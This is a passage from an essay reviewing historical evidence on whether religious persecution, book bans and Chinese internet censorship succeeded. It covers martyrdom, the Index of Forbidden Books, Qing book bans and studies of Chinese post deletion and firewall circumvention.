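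Candida Moss, a scholar of early Christianity, argues in *The Myth of Persecution* (2013) that Rome never persecuted Christians in a sustained way and that later writers invented or reshaped most of the martyr stories. She also distinguishes persecution from prosecution, in which officials punish people under a law they would enforce against anyone. Luke Timothy Johnson objected in *Commonweal* that a death may have happened even if the account of it is unreliable. Kinzig likewise thinks the better accounts basically describe real events. But Moss and her critics agree that persecution was intermittent, which gives little support to Tertullian's view that martyrdom won converts. If martyrs were rare, few pagans can have converted after watching one die.

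Modern data offer no clear support either. According to Christianity Today's *Sorry, Tertullian*, the missiologist Justin Long compared countries' restrictions on religion with the growth of their churches and found no strong correlation. This is weak evidence, because governments may restrict religion in response to church growth.

### Martyrdom as a signal of sincerity

There is still good reason to think martyrs can persuade people. A preacher may profess a belief for money or status, but someone who chooses to die rather than burn a few grains of incense probably means what they say. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays, and argues that people have evolved to give more weight to beliefs whose holders accept suffering or loss for them.

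Suppose an onlooker thinks a sect's members are equally likely to be all sincere or all frauds. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that 20 percent of sincere believers would die rather than recant, but only 1 percent of frauds would. If one member is executed after refusing to recant, the onlooker's estimate of the probability that the sect is sincere rises from 50 percent to 95 percent. If twenty other members then recant in public, the estimate falls to about 22 percent. A government that makes enough members recant may therefore cancel out the effect of its martyrs. Japanese officials seem to have understood this when they tortured priests into renouncing their faith.

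A martyr's sincerity also doesn't make the belief true, and an audience may admire the martyr's courage without adopting the belief. Some people don't admire the courage either. Pliny, who governed part of northern Asia Minor around 112, saw the Christians' refusal to recant as obstinacy and another reason to execute them.

### England's Lollards and the Marian burnings

The Lollards were followers of John Wycliffe, an Oxford theologian who attacked the Church's authority in the late fourteenth century. In 1401 Parliament gave people forty days to hand over Lollard writings and approved burning heretics who refused to recant or who relapsed. After Sir John Oldcastle, a Lollard knight, led a failed revolt in 1414, Parliament ordered secular officials to help the bishops find heretics. The movement lost most of its support among scholars and landowners.

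Lollardy survived among craftsmen and farmers who read English scriptures to one another at home, especially in the Chiltern Hills and Kent. They needed no ordained ministers, and most of those the bishops caught recanted and went home. Bishops were still finding Lollards in the 1520s, when Lutheran books began to arrive from the Continent. Historians disagree about how much the Lollards contributed to the English Reformation, but the authorities had contained them for more than a century.

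The Marian burnings were shorter and far more intense. Mary I, a Catholic who succeeded her Protestant half-brother in 1553, had Parliament revive the old heresy laws from January 1555. In less than four years her officials burned about 280 people, and some 800 Protestants went into exile. Mary died childless in November 1558. Her Protestant half-sister, Elizabeth, succeeded her, and Parliament repealed the laws within months.

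John Foxe, one of the exiles, published the victims' stories in 1563 in *Acts and Monuments*, a huge illustrated book better known as the *Book of Martyrs*. In 1571 church leaders ordered a copy for every cathedral. For centuries the book led English readers to associate Catholicism with cruelty. This is the strongest evidence in this section that persecution can backfire, although most of the damage came after the persecution had ended.

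Foxe could do this only because his side had won. Spain burned its Protestants at about the same time, and nobody there could have published such a book. The historian Eamon Duffy argues in *Fires of Faith* (2009) that Mary's campaign was working, and that burnings became less frequent in 1558 because fewer Protestants were still defiant. That is hard to prove, but a Catholic heir or another twenty years of Mary's rule might well have left English Protestants a small minority.

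### France before and after the wars of religion

Henry II of France set up a special heresy court in Paris in 1547, which Protestants called the Burning Chamber. He conceded in the preamble to his June 1551 Edict of Châteaubriant that earlier measures had failed. He complained that heretics had infected the schools, sat as judges and pushed other judges into tolerating them.

He responded with many more prohibitions. He offered informers a third of a convict's property and banned any book that the Paris theologians had not approved. He forbade his subjects to discuss religion at work or over meals, or to send letters or money to Geneva, where the French exile John Calvin was training pastors. In 1557 he made death the penalty for every heresy conviction.

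Yet by 1562 France had perhaps 1.5 to 2 million Protestants (Huguenots), about a tenth of the population. Geneva had sent them pastors, and many nobles had converted and could protect congregations with armed men. Henry died of a jousting wound in 1559, and his fifteen-year-old son became king. Nothing suggests that Henry's edicts caused the growth, but they failed to stop it because some of the people who had to enforce them sympathized with the Protestants.

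The number of Huguenots later fell under heavier pressure. Starting in Paris on St Bartholomew's Day in August 1572, Catholics killed thousands of them. In Rouen the dead numbered in the hundreds, but the Protestant community fell from about 16,500 to fewer than 3,000 because most of the survivors converted or left. The Edict of Nantes gave the Huguenots legal protection in 1598, but the crown weakened it over the following decades, and many noble families returned to Catholicism.

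The French state failed to stop Protestantism while it was growing, then contained it over two centuries. From 1681 Louis XIV's officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the owners converted, and in 1685 the king revoked the Edict of Nantes. Some 150,000 to 200,000 Huguenots fled abroad, and most of the others became Catholics, at least officially. Secret congregations survived, especially in the mountains of the south, but Protestants made up only about 2 percent of the population in 1787, when the crown granted them civil rights.

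### The Soviet campaign against religion

The Soviet government tried to replace religion as well as suppress it. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) describes "scientific atheism" as a kind of state church, with its own missionaries, weddings and funerals. The League of Militant Atheists claimed more than 5.6 million members in 1932, but that figure is hard to believe because it is about three times the Communist Party's membership. Officials also killed clergy and closed churches. Of the 54,000 Russian Orthodox churches open in 1914, only 4,200 remained in 1941.

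In January 1937 the Soviet government held a census that asked everyone aged 16 or over about their religion. *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* (Corley, 1994) reports that 55.3 million people, or 56 percent of adults, said they were believers, although the newspaper *Pravda* had predicted that few would. The government suppressed the results, officially because of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science" (*The Lost Census*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). The religion figures were only part of the problem, since the population total also exposed the deaths under Stalin's rule.

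The census shows that religious belief survived but also declined. About 93 percent of people over 70 called themselves believers, compared with only 35 percent of those aged 16 to 19, who had grown up under communism. Some of the young may have become religious later, and some were probably hiding their faith. Rumours encouraged false answers in both directions. Some people heard that the state would deport believers, and others heard that it would reopen churches if enough people registered as religious. Corley nevertheless considers the figures broadly accurate.

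Froese blames the failure of Soviet atheism partly on its preachers, who knew little about religion or science and could not answer simple questions. They presented tractors as evidence against God, and peasants fixed crosses to the tractors. Because the state forbade serious debate about atheism, its promoters never had to improve their case. By the highest estimates, fewer than a quarter of Russians were atheists under communism, and the share fell to about 5 percent afterwards.

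But the campaign damaged religious practice much more than belief. Froese, using people's later memories of their childhood, reports that only 4 percent of Russian parents attended church by 1970, and that in half of those families the children did not. Zubovich notes in *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again* that about two-thirds of Russians claimed no religious affiliation in the early 1990s. By 2018, 71 percent identified as Orthodox, but few attended church regularly. The post-Soviet state supported that revival, and for many Russians Orthodoxy is as much a national identity as a faith.

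Some evidence suggests that parts of the larger campaign backfired. Freeze (2012) argues in *Subversive Atheism* that early Soviet policy enabled a religious upsurge in the 1920s. The League's own leader, Yemelyan Yaroslavsky, compared religion to a nail that goes in deeper the harder one hits it (quoted in Froese 2008, *Dreams of Secularization*). Small Protestant groups, which had learned to live with repression under the tsars, disguised Sunday schools as birthday parties and sent their best preachers to funerals. Froese cites figures showing that non-Orthodox Christians rose from 11 percent of Russians in 1900 to 31 percent in 1970, but that category includes hidden Christians, so the increase may exaggerate how many people joined new churches.

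### Why did East Germany stay secular?

East Germany's communists killed far fewer believers and had more lasting success. In 1950 about 92 percent of East Germans belonged to a church, and by 1989 only about 30 percent did. No revival followed, and in a 2008 survey about half of people in the former East said they did not believe in God.

The government concentrated on teenagers. In 1954 it introduced the Jugendweihe, a secular coming-of-age ceremony meant to replace Protestant confirmation. Young people who refused risked losing their place in upper secondary school or university. Participation rose from less than a fifth of those eligible in 1955 to about four-fifths in 1959. Most parents did not have to renounce anything themselves, but each year fewer children formally joined the church. A similar ceremony in Soviet Estonia grew from 36 participants in 1957 to 7,000 in 1961, while church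 confirmations fell from 10,000 to 2,730, and then to 488 by 1970. Estonia is also still very secular.

West Germany provides a rough comparison. Church membership there fell by about 11 percentage points over the same period, from roughly 96 to 85 percent. Subtracting that from East Germany's fall of 62 points leaves an apparent effect of about 50 points.

The real effect could be considerably smaller. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the two parts of Germany already differed before the war, including in church attendance, which was lower in the East. About a fifth of East Germany's population also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. If churchgoers were more likely to leave, migration accounts for some of the secularization. Comparing East Germany with Russia is also difficult because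 East Germany was mostly Protestant and had no national church for a new government to promote after 1990. Communist rule also failed to secularize Poland, where Catholicism was closely tied to national identity.

### Testing the explanations

| Target | Powerful protectors | Refuge abroad | Length of campaign | State's reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Christians, 249–313 | Few until Constantine | Little | 1 to 10 years at a time | Uneven | Survived, then won power |
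| Lollards | Mostly lost after 1414 | Little | Over a century | Moderate | Contained |
| English Protestants under Mary | The next queen | Yes | Under 4 years | Strong in places | Survived, then won power |
| French Protestants to 1598 | Many nobles | Yes | Decades, with truces | Weak | Survived as a large minority |
| French Protestants after 1685 | Few | Yes | About a century | Strong | Contained |
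| Soviet believers | Almost none | Little | 70 years, with pauses | Strong in public | Belief outlasted practice |
| East German Christians | Few | Easy until 1961 | 40 years | Strong | Lasting decline |

Powerful protectors made the greatest difference in France, where nobles could defend congregations by force, and in England, where a Protestant inherited the throne. They don't explain how the Lollards survived for a century after losing their protectors, or how religious belief survived in the Soviet Union. Christianity came to dominate the Roman Empire because Constantine supported it, but it had already survived persecution under the emperors Decius and Valerian.

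Refuge abroad kept English Protestant leaders alive and supplied French congregations with pastors. It could also weaken a movement at home by drawing members away. Louis XIV lost valuable subjects when the Huguenots fled, but fewer Protestants remained in France. Emigration may also have shrunk East Germany's churches. Neither the Lollards nor Soviet believers had much access to a foreign base.

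The Roman and Marian campaigns fit the idea that persecution fails when it is too short. They ended mostly because rulers died, were captured or lost power, so their failure is little evidence of the victims' strength. The Soviet campaign was long and still failed, although its intensity varied. Stalin allowed thousands of churches to reopen during the Second World War, and Nikita Khrushchev began closing them again in 1959.

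Weak enforcement explains much of why persecution failed in Rome and early Protestant France, where officials took bribes or sympathized with the accused. It doesn't explain the failure in the Soviet Union, which could close nearly every church but could not easily find out what grandmothers taught at home. East Germany's leaders got around a similar problem by making families choose, at a public ceremony, between the church and their child's education.

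The idea that martyrs persuade others by showing their sincerity fits Marian England best. But willingness to die for a faith does not predict which movements survive. The Cathars also died for theirs and still disappeared, and Rouen's Protestants abandoned theirs in large numbers after a massacre. Whether anyone sees the deaths probably matters too. Mary's officials burned people in front of crowds, and Foxe later described the burnings for people who had not been there. Stalin's police shot priests in secret and often lied to their families about what had happened.

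## What did banning books do to what people wrote and read?

Governments and churches that banned books usually reduced how many were printed in the places they controlled. The bans also discouraged authors and publishers from producing works that nobody had banned, and in China this seems to have been the larger effect. But a press across the border could keep a banned book in print, and smugglers brought such books to readers in eighteenth-century France.

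### How the Index of Forbidden Books worked

Theology professors drew up the first systematic lists of forbidden books, in Paris in 1544 and Louvain in 1546. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) reports that the Index condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half of these contained nothing against religion, and the Church banned them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

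Printers and booksellers objected, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced the list with a milder one. Its first part named authors whose works were all forbidden, including any they had yet to write. The second listed particular books by Catholics, and the third dealt with anonymous works. Ten general rules accompanied the list. They required a bishop and an inquisitor to license each book before publication, according to Bridwell Library's *Ten Rules for the Censorship of Texts*. They also allowed a generally sound book with a few heresies to circulate once someone had corrected it.

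This correction was called expurgation, and readers often did it by hand. Not Even Past describes copies, studied by the historian Hannah Marcus, in which readers inked out names, glued blank paper over passages and cut out pages. Editors in Florence worked until 1573 on a version of Boccaccio's *Decameron* that satisfied the censors. In it, students rather than monks smuggled girls into their rooms. In 1620 the Church published about ten corrections to Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth, mostly to make his claims sound hypothetical. The historian Owen Gingerich later tracked down hundreds of surviving copies. Owners in Italy had corrected more than half of theirs, but owners in France and Spain had corrected almost none.

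Enforcement depended on local officials. In Venice they searched the customs house, shops and storerooms, fined booksellers who held forbidden volumes and burned the books. Venetian booksellers dumped contraband into the canals when they saw priests coming, according to a New York Review of Books review of Robin Vose's history of the Index. The Church set up a permanent department for the Index in 1571, but it never had enough people to read the books. Some censors copied titles straight from the catalogue of the Frankfurt book fair, and in 1575 a Vatican official wished that nobody would print anything for several years so he could catch up.

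The rules restricted people without connections the most. Doctors, scientists and aristocratic scholars could ask for permission to keep banned books. In 1574 inquisitors took the only three books owned by Domenico, a cobbler in north-eastern Italy: the *Decameron*, a chivalric poem and the New Testament. He told them he would never read again. The Church did not allow ordinary Italians to read the Bible in their own language until 1757.

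### Did printers obey?

Becker and colleagues matched the authors on the sixteenth-century lists with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list, they compared how often printers in nearby cities published listed and unlisted authors in the three decades before and after the list appeared. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one with the northern and southern pamphlets.

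Before the Paris list of 1544, an author who would appear on it had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The list reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. By the same measure, the Louvain list cut the printing of banned authors by half, and the Venetian list of 1549 cut it by about three-quarters. Printing of banned authors and of other authors had followed similar trends before the lists, which makes it more likely that the lists caused the drop.

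Other lists had less effect. The Roman Index made it somewhat less likely that a city would print a banned author at all, but had no clear effect on the number of editions. Becker and colleagues also found little change in Spain, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers there, and the ten leading Protestant authors had hardly ever appeared in Spanish editions.

Political borders also mattered. After the Munich list of 1582, a banned author's chance of being printed in a given city fell by 1.2 percentage points in Bavaria but by only 0.2 points elsewhere, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Compliance was also generally stronger in areas where many places were named after saints. Some printers may have obeyed because they were devout, although place names coined centuries earlier are only a rough guide to a printer's faith.

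A fall in local printing can overstate a ban's effect on the spread of an idea. Suppose Paris printers cut their output of a banned author from 90 editions to 30, and printers in Geneva and Amsterdam add 40. Paris output has fallen by two-thirds, but total output has fallen by only 20 editions. The Paris lists did shift business to Holland and to Lyon and other provincial towns, where the Paris theologians had little power. Printers in northern Italy had once published Luther, but production of his works moved increasingly to Protestant territories in the north-east.

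### Did thinkers leave as well?

Becker and colleagues also asked whether censorship influenced where notable people lived. They took 3,670 people from a German biographical dictionary and treated each person's place of death as the last place they worked. Nearly four in five died somewhere other than their birthplace.

Cities that printed more banned books attracted more of these people, after accounting for each city's total printing. Among 129 larger cities, an extra 100 banned editions in a decade was associated with about 0.2 more notable newcomers, compared with an average of 0.34 per city. The pattern appeared in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, where printing a book that Rome had banned was hardly an act of defiance.

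Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert conclude in *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022) that the Church lost creative people from the places it controlled. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. A tolerant ruler or a good university could have attracted both scholars and adventurous printers. The newcomers may also have written some of the banned books, in which case they brought the books to the city rather than the books attracting them.

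### How much did Italian scholarship lose?

Italy was Europe's leading centre of learning in the fifteenth century but had fallen well behind by the eighteenth. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate how much of this decline censorship caused. They collected data on 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted every edition of their work in modern library catalogues. The median scholar active between 1470 and 1539 had 93 publications. The median fell to 27 for those active between 1680 and 1749, although the European median had barely changed.

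The Church censored only 5 to 11 percent of these scholars in any period, but those it censored were among the most important. The median censored scholar of 1470 to 1539 had almost 1,200 publications, about thirteen times the median for all scholars. By the last period the ratio had fallen to about six. Talented people may have moved to safer subjects, as Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics for canon law.

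To estimate what would have happened without censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the previous one. Books are either compliant or revolutionary, which here means contrary to Church doctrine. Each author offers a printer one project of each kind, and the printer chooses the more valuable. When the Church removes some revolutionary books, the next generation has fewer to learn from, writes worse ones, and printers choose compliant projects more often. If the odds are the ratio of revolutionary to compliant printers, the model reduces to a short formula:

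odds in the next generation = (1 − share of revolutionary books removed) × odds²

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18 percent of revolutionary books in each generation, which their model sets at 70 years. The table applies the formula to a starting share of 51.5 percent, and its results are close to theirs.

| Period | Revolutionary share with censorship | Without censorship |
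|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% |
| 1610–1679 | 41% | 56% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% |

In the model, revolutionary books take over without censorship once they have more than half the market. Removing 18 percent of them raises that threshold to about 55 percent, so modest censorship makes them decline in Italy instead of taking over. The effect is this large partly because Italy happened to start near the threshold.

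Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, average log publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher by the final period. That is a rise from 4.2 to 6.0 on the log scale, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications. About half of the loss comes from talent moving into compliant work and the rest from the shortage of revolutionary books to learn from. By comparison, undoing Italy's economic decline would have raised the log average by 12 percent.

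Changing the model's assumptions or the sample of scholars gives estimates between 27 and 59 percent. All of them rely on losses compounding from one generation to the next, and no one can observe an Italy without the Index. The model does reproduce Britain's rise fairly well with censorship turned off and a lower starting level of knowledge, but Britain differed from Italy in ways the model leaves out. I think the evidence that censorship hurt Italian scholarship is good, but I find a sixfold loss hard to believe.

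### China's largest book ban

In 1772 the Qianlong emperor ordered scholars to assemble the Siku Quanshu, or Complete Library in Four Sections, a vast collection of Chinese writing. The Qing dynasty was Manchu and ruled a mostly Han Chinese population, so he also used the project to find books that questioned its right to rule. By 1783 officials had catalogued about 10,000 approved works and banned about 3,100 others.

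*Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) tracks Chinese publishing after the bans. It covers 161,007 titles from the 1660s to the 1940s, sorted into 50 categories that Chinese librarians had used for centuries. The emperor's censors had banned a large share of the books in some categories, such as chronicle history and military strategy, and few or none in others, such as medicine. On average, they had banned 12 percent.

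Before the campaign, heavily and lightly censored categories had followed similar trends. From 1773 to 1839, a category with a ban rate 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 18 percent fewer titles than it otherwise would have. The gap closed after 1840, as Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, foreign powers forced it to open ports to trade, and a huge civil war weakened the state further. The recovery was strongest in the treaty ports, where the government lost control first. State publishers did not return to the censored subjects until the dynasty fell in 1911.

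The emperor had never banned most of the missing books. Bai and colleagues used the words in book titles to measure how closely each book resembled the banned ones. About 85 percent of titles were not especially similar to them, but the number of these titles also fell in heavily censored categories. Fewer new topics appeared, and the number of publishers in a category fell by 22 percent for the same difference in ban rates.

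The comparison between categories can overstate the loss of books. If a publisher dropped a military history and printed a medical book instead, the gap between the two categories would grow by two titles, although China had lost no books overall. The catalogue also includes only books that survived into modern times, and the titles cannot show whether publishers were avoiding a subject or readers had stopped asking for it.

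### Why people censored themselves

The Qing government punished few people for banned books, but it punished some of them severely. In 1777 it executed Wang Xihou because his dictionary printed the personal names of emperors in full, which was taboo. The emperor also removed the provincial governor for recommending a much lighter penalty. Authors and officials could both learn from such a case that it was safer to be too strict.

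A small risk of ruin can change what people publish. Suppose a publisher expects to earn 50 silver coins from a history of a border war and 40 from a medical handbook. If the history carries a 1 percent chance of a prosecution that would cost 2,000 coins, its expected earnings fall to 30, and the handbook becomes the better choice. A government that prosecutes one such history in a hundred can therefore prevent most of the others from appearing. Vague rules deter even more books, because publishers who don't know exactly what is banned will also avoid books that might be allowed.

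This also helps explain why Chinese publishing recovered. The campaign destroyed many books, but publishers could return to a subject once the danger had passed. Bai and colleagues found that subjects in which many banned books had disappeared recovered about as well as those in which the banned books had survived, which suggests that the loss of texts was not the main problem.

Authors, as well as publishers, seem to have censored themselves. After 1840, publishers were again willing to print authors who had died before the campaign, including those who wrote on sensitive subjects. But authors who had lived through the decades of censorship remained under-represented in those subjects, probably because they had never written the missing books.

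Fear could also deter writers who lived beyond the censors' reach. René Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power, when he heard in 1633 that the Church had condemned Galileo. He withheld *The World*, a nearly finished book that assumed the Earth moves. It appeared in 1664, fourteen years after his death.

The evidence that fear was the main cause is stronger for China than for Italy. In Blasutto and de la Croix's basic model of Italy, people move to compliant work because good revolutionary books have become scarce, and fear plays no part. Blasutto and de la Croix add fear only when testing how robust their results are.

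### Banned books in pre-revolutionary France

By the 1780s, France had nearly 200 royal censors, and its police raided bookshops. But publishers in neighbouring countries made money by printing books in French that the censors would not allow. The American historian Robert Darnton spent decades studying the papers of one of these publishers, the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, just across the Swiss border.

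In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Darnton used orders from French booksellers to rank banned books by demand. The book trade called them "philosophical books", a term that covered atheist treatises, political scandal and pornography. Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel *The Year 2440*, about a Parisian who wakes up in a future without priests or monks, ranked first. The Church put it on the Index, and Charles III of Spain reportedly burned a copy himself. A scandalous biography of Madame du Barry, Louis XV's mistress, ranked second.

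Smugglers carried these books over the Jura mountains in packs or hid the loose sheets among those of permitted books. Some sold a kind of insurance, promising to repay the owner if customs officers seized the shipment, so booksellers who could pay were able to treat the ban as a business expense.

Some officials did not want the system strictly enforced. Malesherbes, who administered the book trade from 1750 to 1763, let many books appear with unofficial permission. He wrote that someone who had read only the books published with full official approval would be almost a century behind everyone else.

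Later research has made the illegal trade look less dominant. The historians Simon Burrows and Mark Curran used the Swiss firm's accounts to trace about 400,000 copies of some 4,000 titles. They found that the firm sold books across much of Europe and mainly promoted those it had printed itself, so its sales are a poor guide to French reading as a whole. Burrows also examined French records of legal reprints and of pirated stock that the government had agreed to legalize. Religious books were far more prominent in those records than in Darnton's account. Darnton had checked his ranking against police raids, customs seizures and other dealers' catalogues, so banned books almost certainly circulated widely, but it is much less clear how much of French reading they made up.

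Not everyone who read the banned books accepted their claims. Darnton argued that the books weakened respect for the French monarchy before the Revolution of 1789. The historian Roger Chartier replied that people could enjoy scandal about the king's mistress without believing it, and that many of the buyers were nobles and officials with strong reasons to keep the old order.

The French state could also restrict the book trade more tightly when it wanted to. In June 1783 the foreign minister, Vergennes, ordered that all imported books go first to Paris for inspection, even those going from Geneva to Lyon. Darnton found that this damaged the Swiss firm's French trade more than years of earlier rules had. By then, however, French readers had been buying banned books for decades.

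### Stopping, slowing or moving an idea

A ban can destroy a text without destroying the ideas in it. Of the 3,102 books that the Qing banned, 1,319 are lost, but people were writing about the same subjects again by the middle of the nineteenth century. The ban only delayed work on these subjects, but a reader who lived from 1775 to 1835 would have died before the delay ended.

A delay also does more harm when other countries are not delayed. China restricted publishing for decades during Europe's Industrial Revolution. But only about a tenth of the Chinese titles were on natural science, so the bans can explain at most a small part of why China fell behind in technology.

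Censorship that drives an idea abroad may do little harm to the world but a lot to the censor's own country. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a Dutch firm published his last major book, on mechanics, in Leiden in 1638. European physicists still had the book, but Italy lost some of its lead in physics. A ruler who cares only about what his own subjects read may accept that loss, but he must then stop the books from coming back. Spain largely managed to keep Protestant books out, while France was surrounded by foreign presses and had many booksellers willing to buy from them.

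## How do autocracies limit ideas online?

Autocracies limit ideas online mainly by making them inconvenient to reach. China's Great Firewall has blocked foreign websites since 2003, but people can get past it, much as they once smuggled forbidden books across the French border. Doing so can cost less than three dollars a month, yet most Chinese internet users don't bother. When researchers gave Beijing students free access to blocked news, almost none read it until the researchers paid them to.

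### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who specializes in Chinese censorship, divides its methods into fear, friction and flooding (*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2017). Fear is the threat of punishment. China's speech laws are vague enough to apply to almost anyone, but the government mostly uses them against journalists, activists and people with large followings.

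Friction makes information take slightly more time or money to reach. A virtual private network (VPN) gets past the firewall by routing a user's traffic through a server abroad, but the user has to find one, install it and often pay for it. Deleting social media posts also creates friction, because the news usually remains available somewhere but takes longer to find. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people miss the rest. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that Chinese government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names, mostly praising the state and timed to coincide with crises.

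Roberts compares friction to a tax. Suppose 1,000 people would read a foreign report about a failing bank if the link opened at once, but only 50 of them would spend twenty minutes setting up a VPN to read it. The state has kept the report from 950 people without arresting anybody. In the surveys Roberts cites, only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used a VPN. People who knew the firewall could be bypassed but hadn't bypassed it said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome, and very few mentioned fear. Those who did bypass it were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

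A leaky firewall has advantages for the government. Companies and scientists who need foreign websites can pay to reach them, so they have less reason to demand the firewall's removal. Friction is also easy to mistake for a technical fault. In one of Roberts's surveys, only about half of the urban internet users knew the firewall existed. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes a similar effect in Venezuela, where attackers overload news sites with traffic and most readers give up without asking why the page won't load.

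Friction works less well when people badly want the information. VPN use rose in the days after the 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin. It can also rise when a state suddenly blocks something people use habitually. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found this effect when China blocked Instagram in 2014.

### Which posts do Chinese censors delete?

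For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, and then checked repeatedly which ones had been removed. For the first half of 2011, they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

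When censors deleted a post, they usually did so within a day. A topic's political sensitivity mattered less than one might expect. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16 percent of posts on the least sensitive.

The event that people were discussing mattered much more. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of posts, matched each to an event in the news, and compared the deletion rate during the burst with the rate at other times. For events with what they called collective action potential, the rate was 27 percentage points higher on average during bursts. These events were protests and other organized crowds, news about people who had organized them before, and nationalist anger of a kind that had led to protests. For government policies and other news, the rate was slightly lower during bursts.

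Whether Chinese censors removed a post depended more on its topic than on whether it supported the government. They removed about 80 percent of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, and about 10 percent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, with similar rates for supportive and critical posts. They left up a post that called a city government in Shaanxi "shameless with greed", but deleted many posts about a false rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but it had sent crowds to the shops.

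In this study, China's censors deleted posts about events around which people might gather, even if the posts did not call for anything. People often summarize the study less accurately, as showing that China deletes calls to protest and tolerates criticism. Deletion also stayed high all the time on two subjects, pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

Deleting these posts makes sense if protest is a complex contagion, meaning that people join only after seeing others join. The censors let people see that others were angry but tried to hide gatherings from them.

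The study could not count posts that keyword filters stopped before publication, or posts that people were afraid to write, so the criticism that survived may have been milder than what people thought. *Dilemma of Criticism* also cites research which found that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both findings may be right, since censors can give newspapers and blogging sites different orders. The study's data come from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power. Roberts reports that punishment for speech has increased under him, and Karpa and colleagues note that machine-learning systems now do some of the work censors used to do by hand.

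### What students did with free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when the firewall is no longer an obstacle. In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one of the most elite in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship and randomly divided the rest into four groups.

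| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouraged to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |
| Existing users | 331 | Had their own | No |

The free tool was fast and normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, students could take four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Chen and Yang logged the foreign browsing of everyone who used the tool, with the students' agreement, and surveyed all the groups after 6 and 18 months. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the last survey, at similar rates in each group.

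Free access alone made almost no difference to what news the students read. Only 55 percent of the access-only group activated the tool, while 86 percent of students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated theirs within a week. Active users in the access-only group spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, chiefly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly visited blocked news sites.

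Encouragement raised activation of the tool by 14 percentage points. The newsletters did little to increase reading, but once the quizzes began, students who had activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, more than 40 percent of the 12.9 minutes averaged by the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States. The students kept reading for the remaining year of the experiment without being paid. About 23 percent of the encouraged group then bought a subscription to the tool with their own money.

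Their beliefs also changed. In the final survey, students with access and encouragement averaged 0.9 more correct answers than other students on seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not reported. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 percent that year, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students did. Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. About 35 percent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21 percent of other students, but they were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

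These changes did not always make the students more accurate. They guessed that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, but it ended at 3,307. They also overestimated American economic growth by more than the control group did.

Fear of answering honestly probably doesn't explain the results. Chen and Yang used a version of the list experiment to estimate that 69.7 percent of students did not completely trust the central government. When they asked other students directly, 68.9 percent said so.

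The changes in belief persisted after 18 months, but the students had kept their free access until just before the final survey, so nobody knows whether their opinions would have reverted if the firewall had blocked them again.

### How much reached their roommates?

When a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, each roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Students lived four to a room, so an informed student passed the news to about 0.38 roommates on average (3 × 0.127). This reproduction number is well below one, the level needed for news to keep spreading. At the same rate, a student would need about eight such close contacts to reach that level.

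Some news spread more easily between roommates. Among students with no informed source in the room, 56 percent could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, some linked to relatives of Chinese leaders. Among those with one treated roommate, 78 percent could. Chen and Yang did not observe conversations with friends outside the dormitory room, so the true reproduction number was probably higher than 0.38. But these figures measure only knowledge of facts, and roommates showed no consistent change in political attitudes.

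Chen and Yang suggest several reasons why so little news spread. Students who hadn't heard of an event couldn't ask about it, and those who had tended to assume everyone else had too. Talking about censored news may also have felt riskier than reading it alone.

### Why low demand protects the firewall

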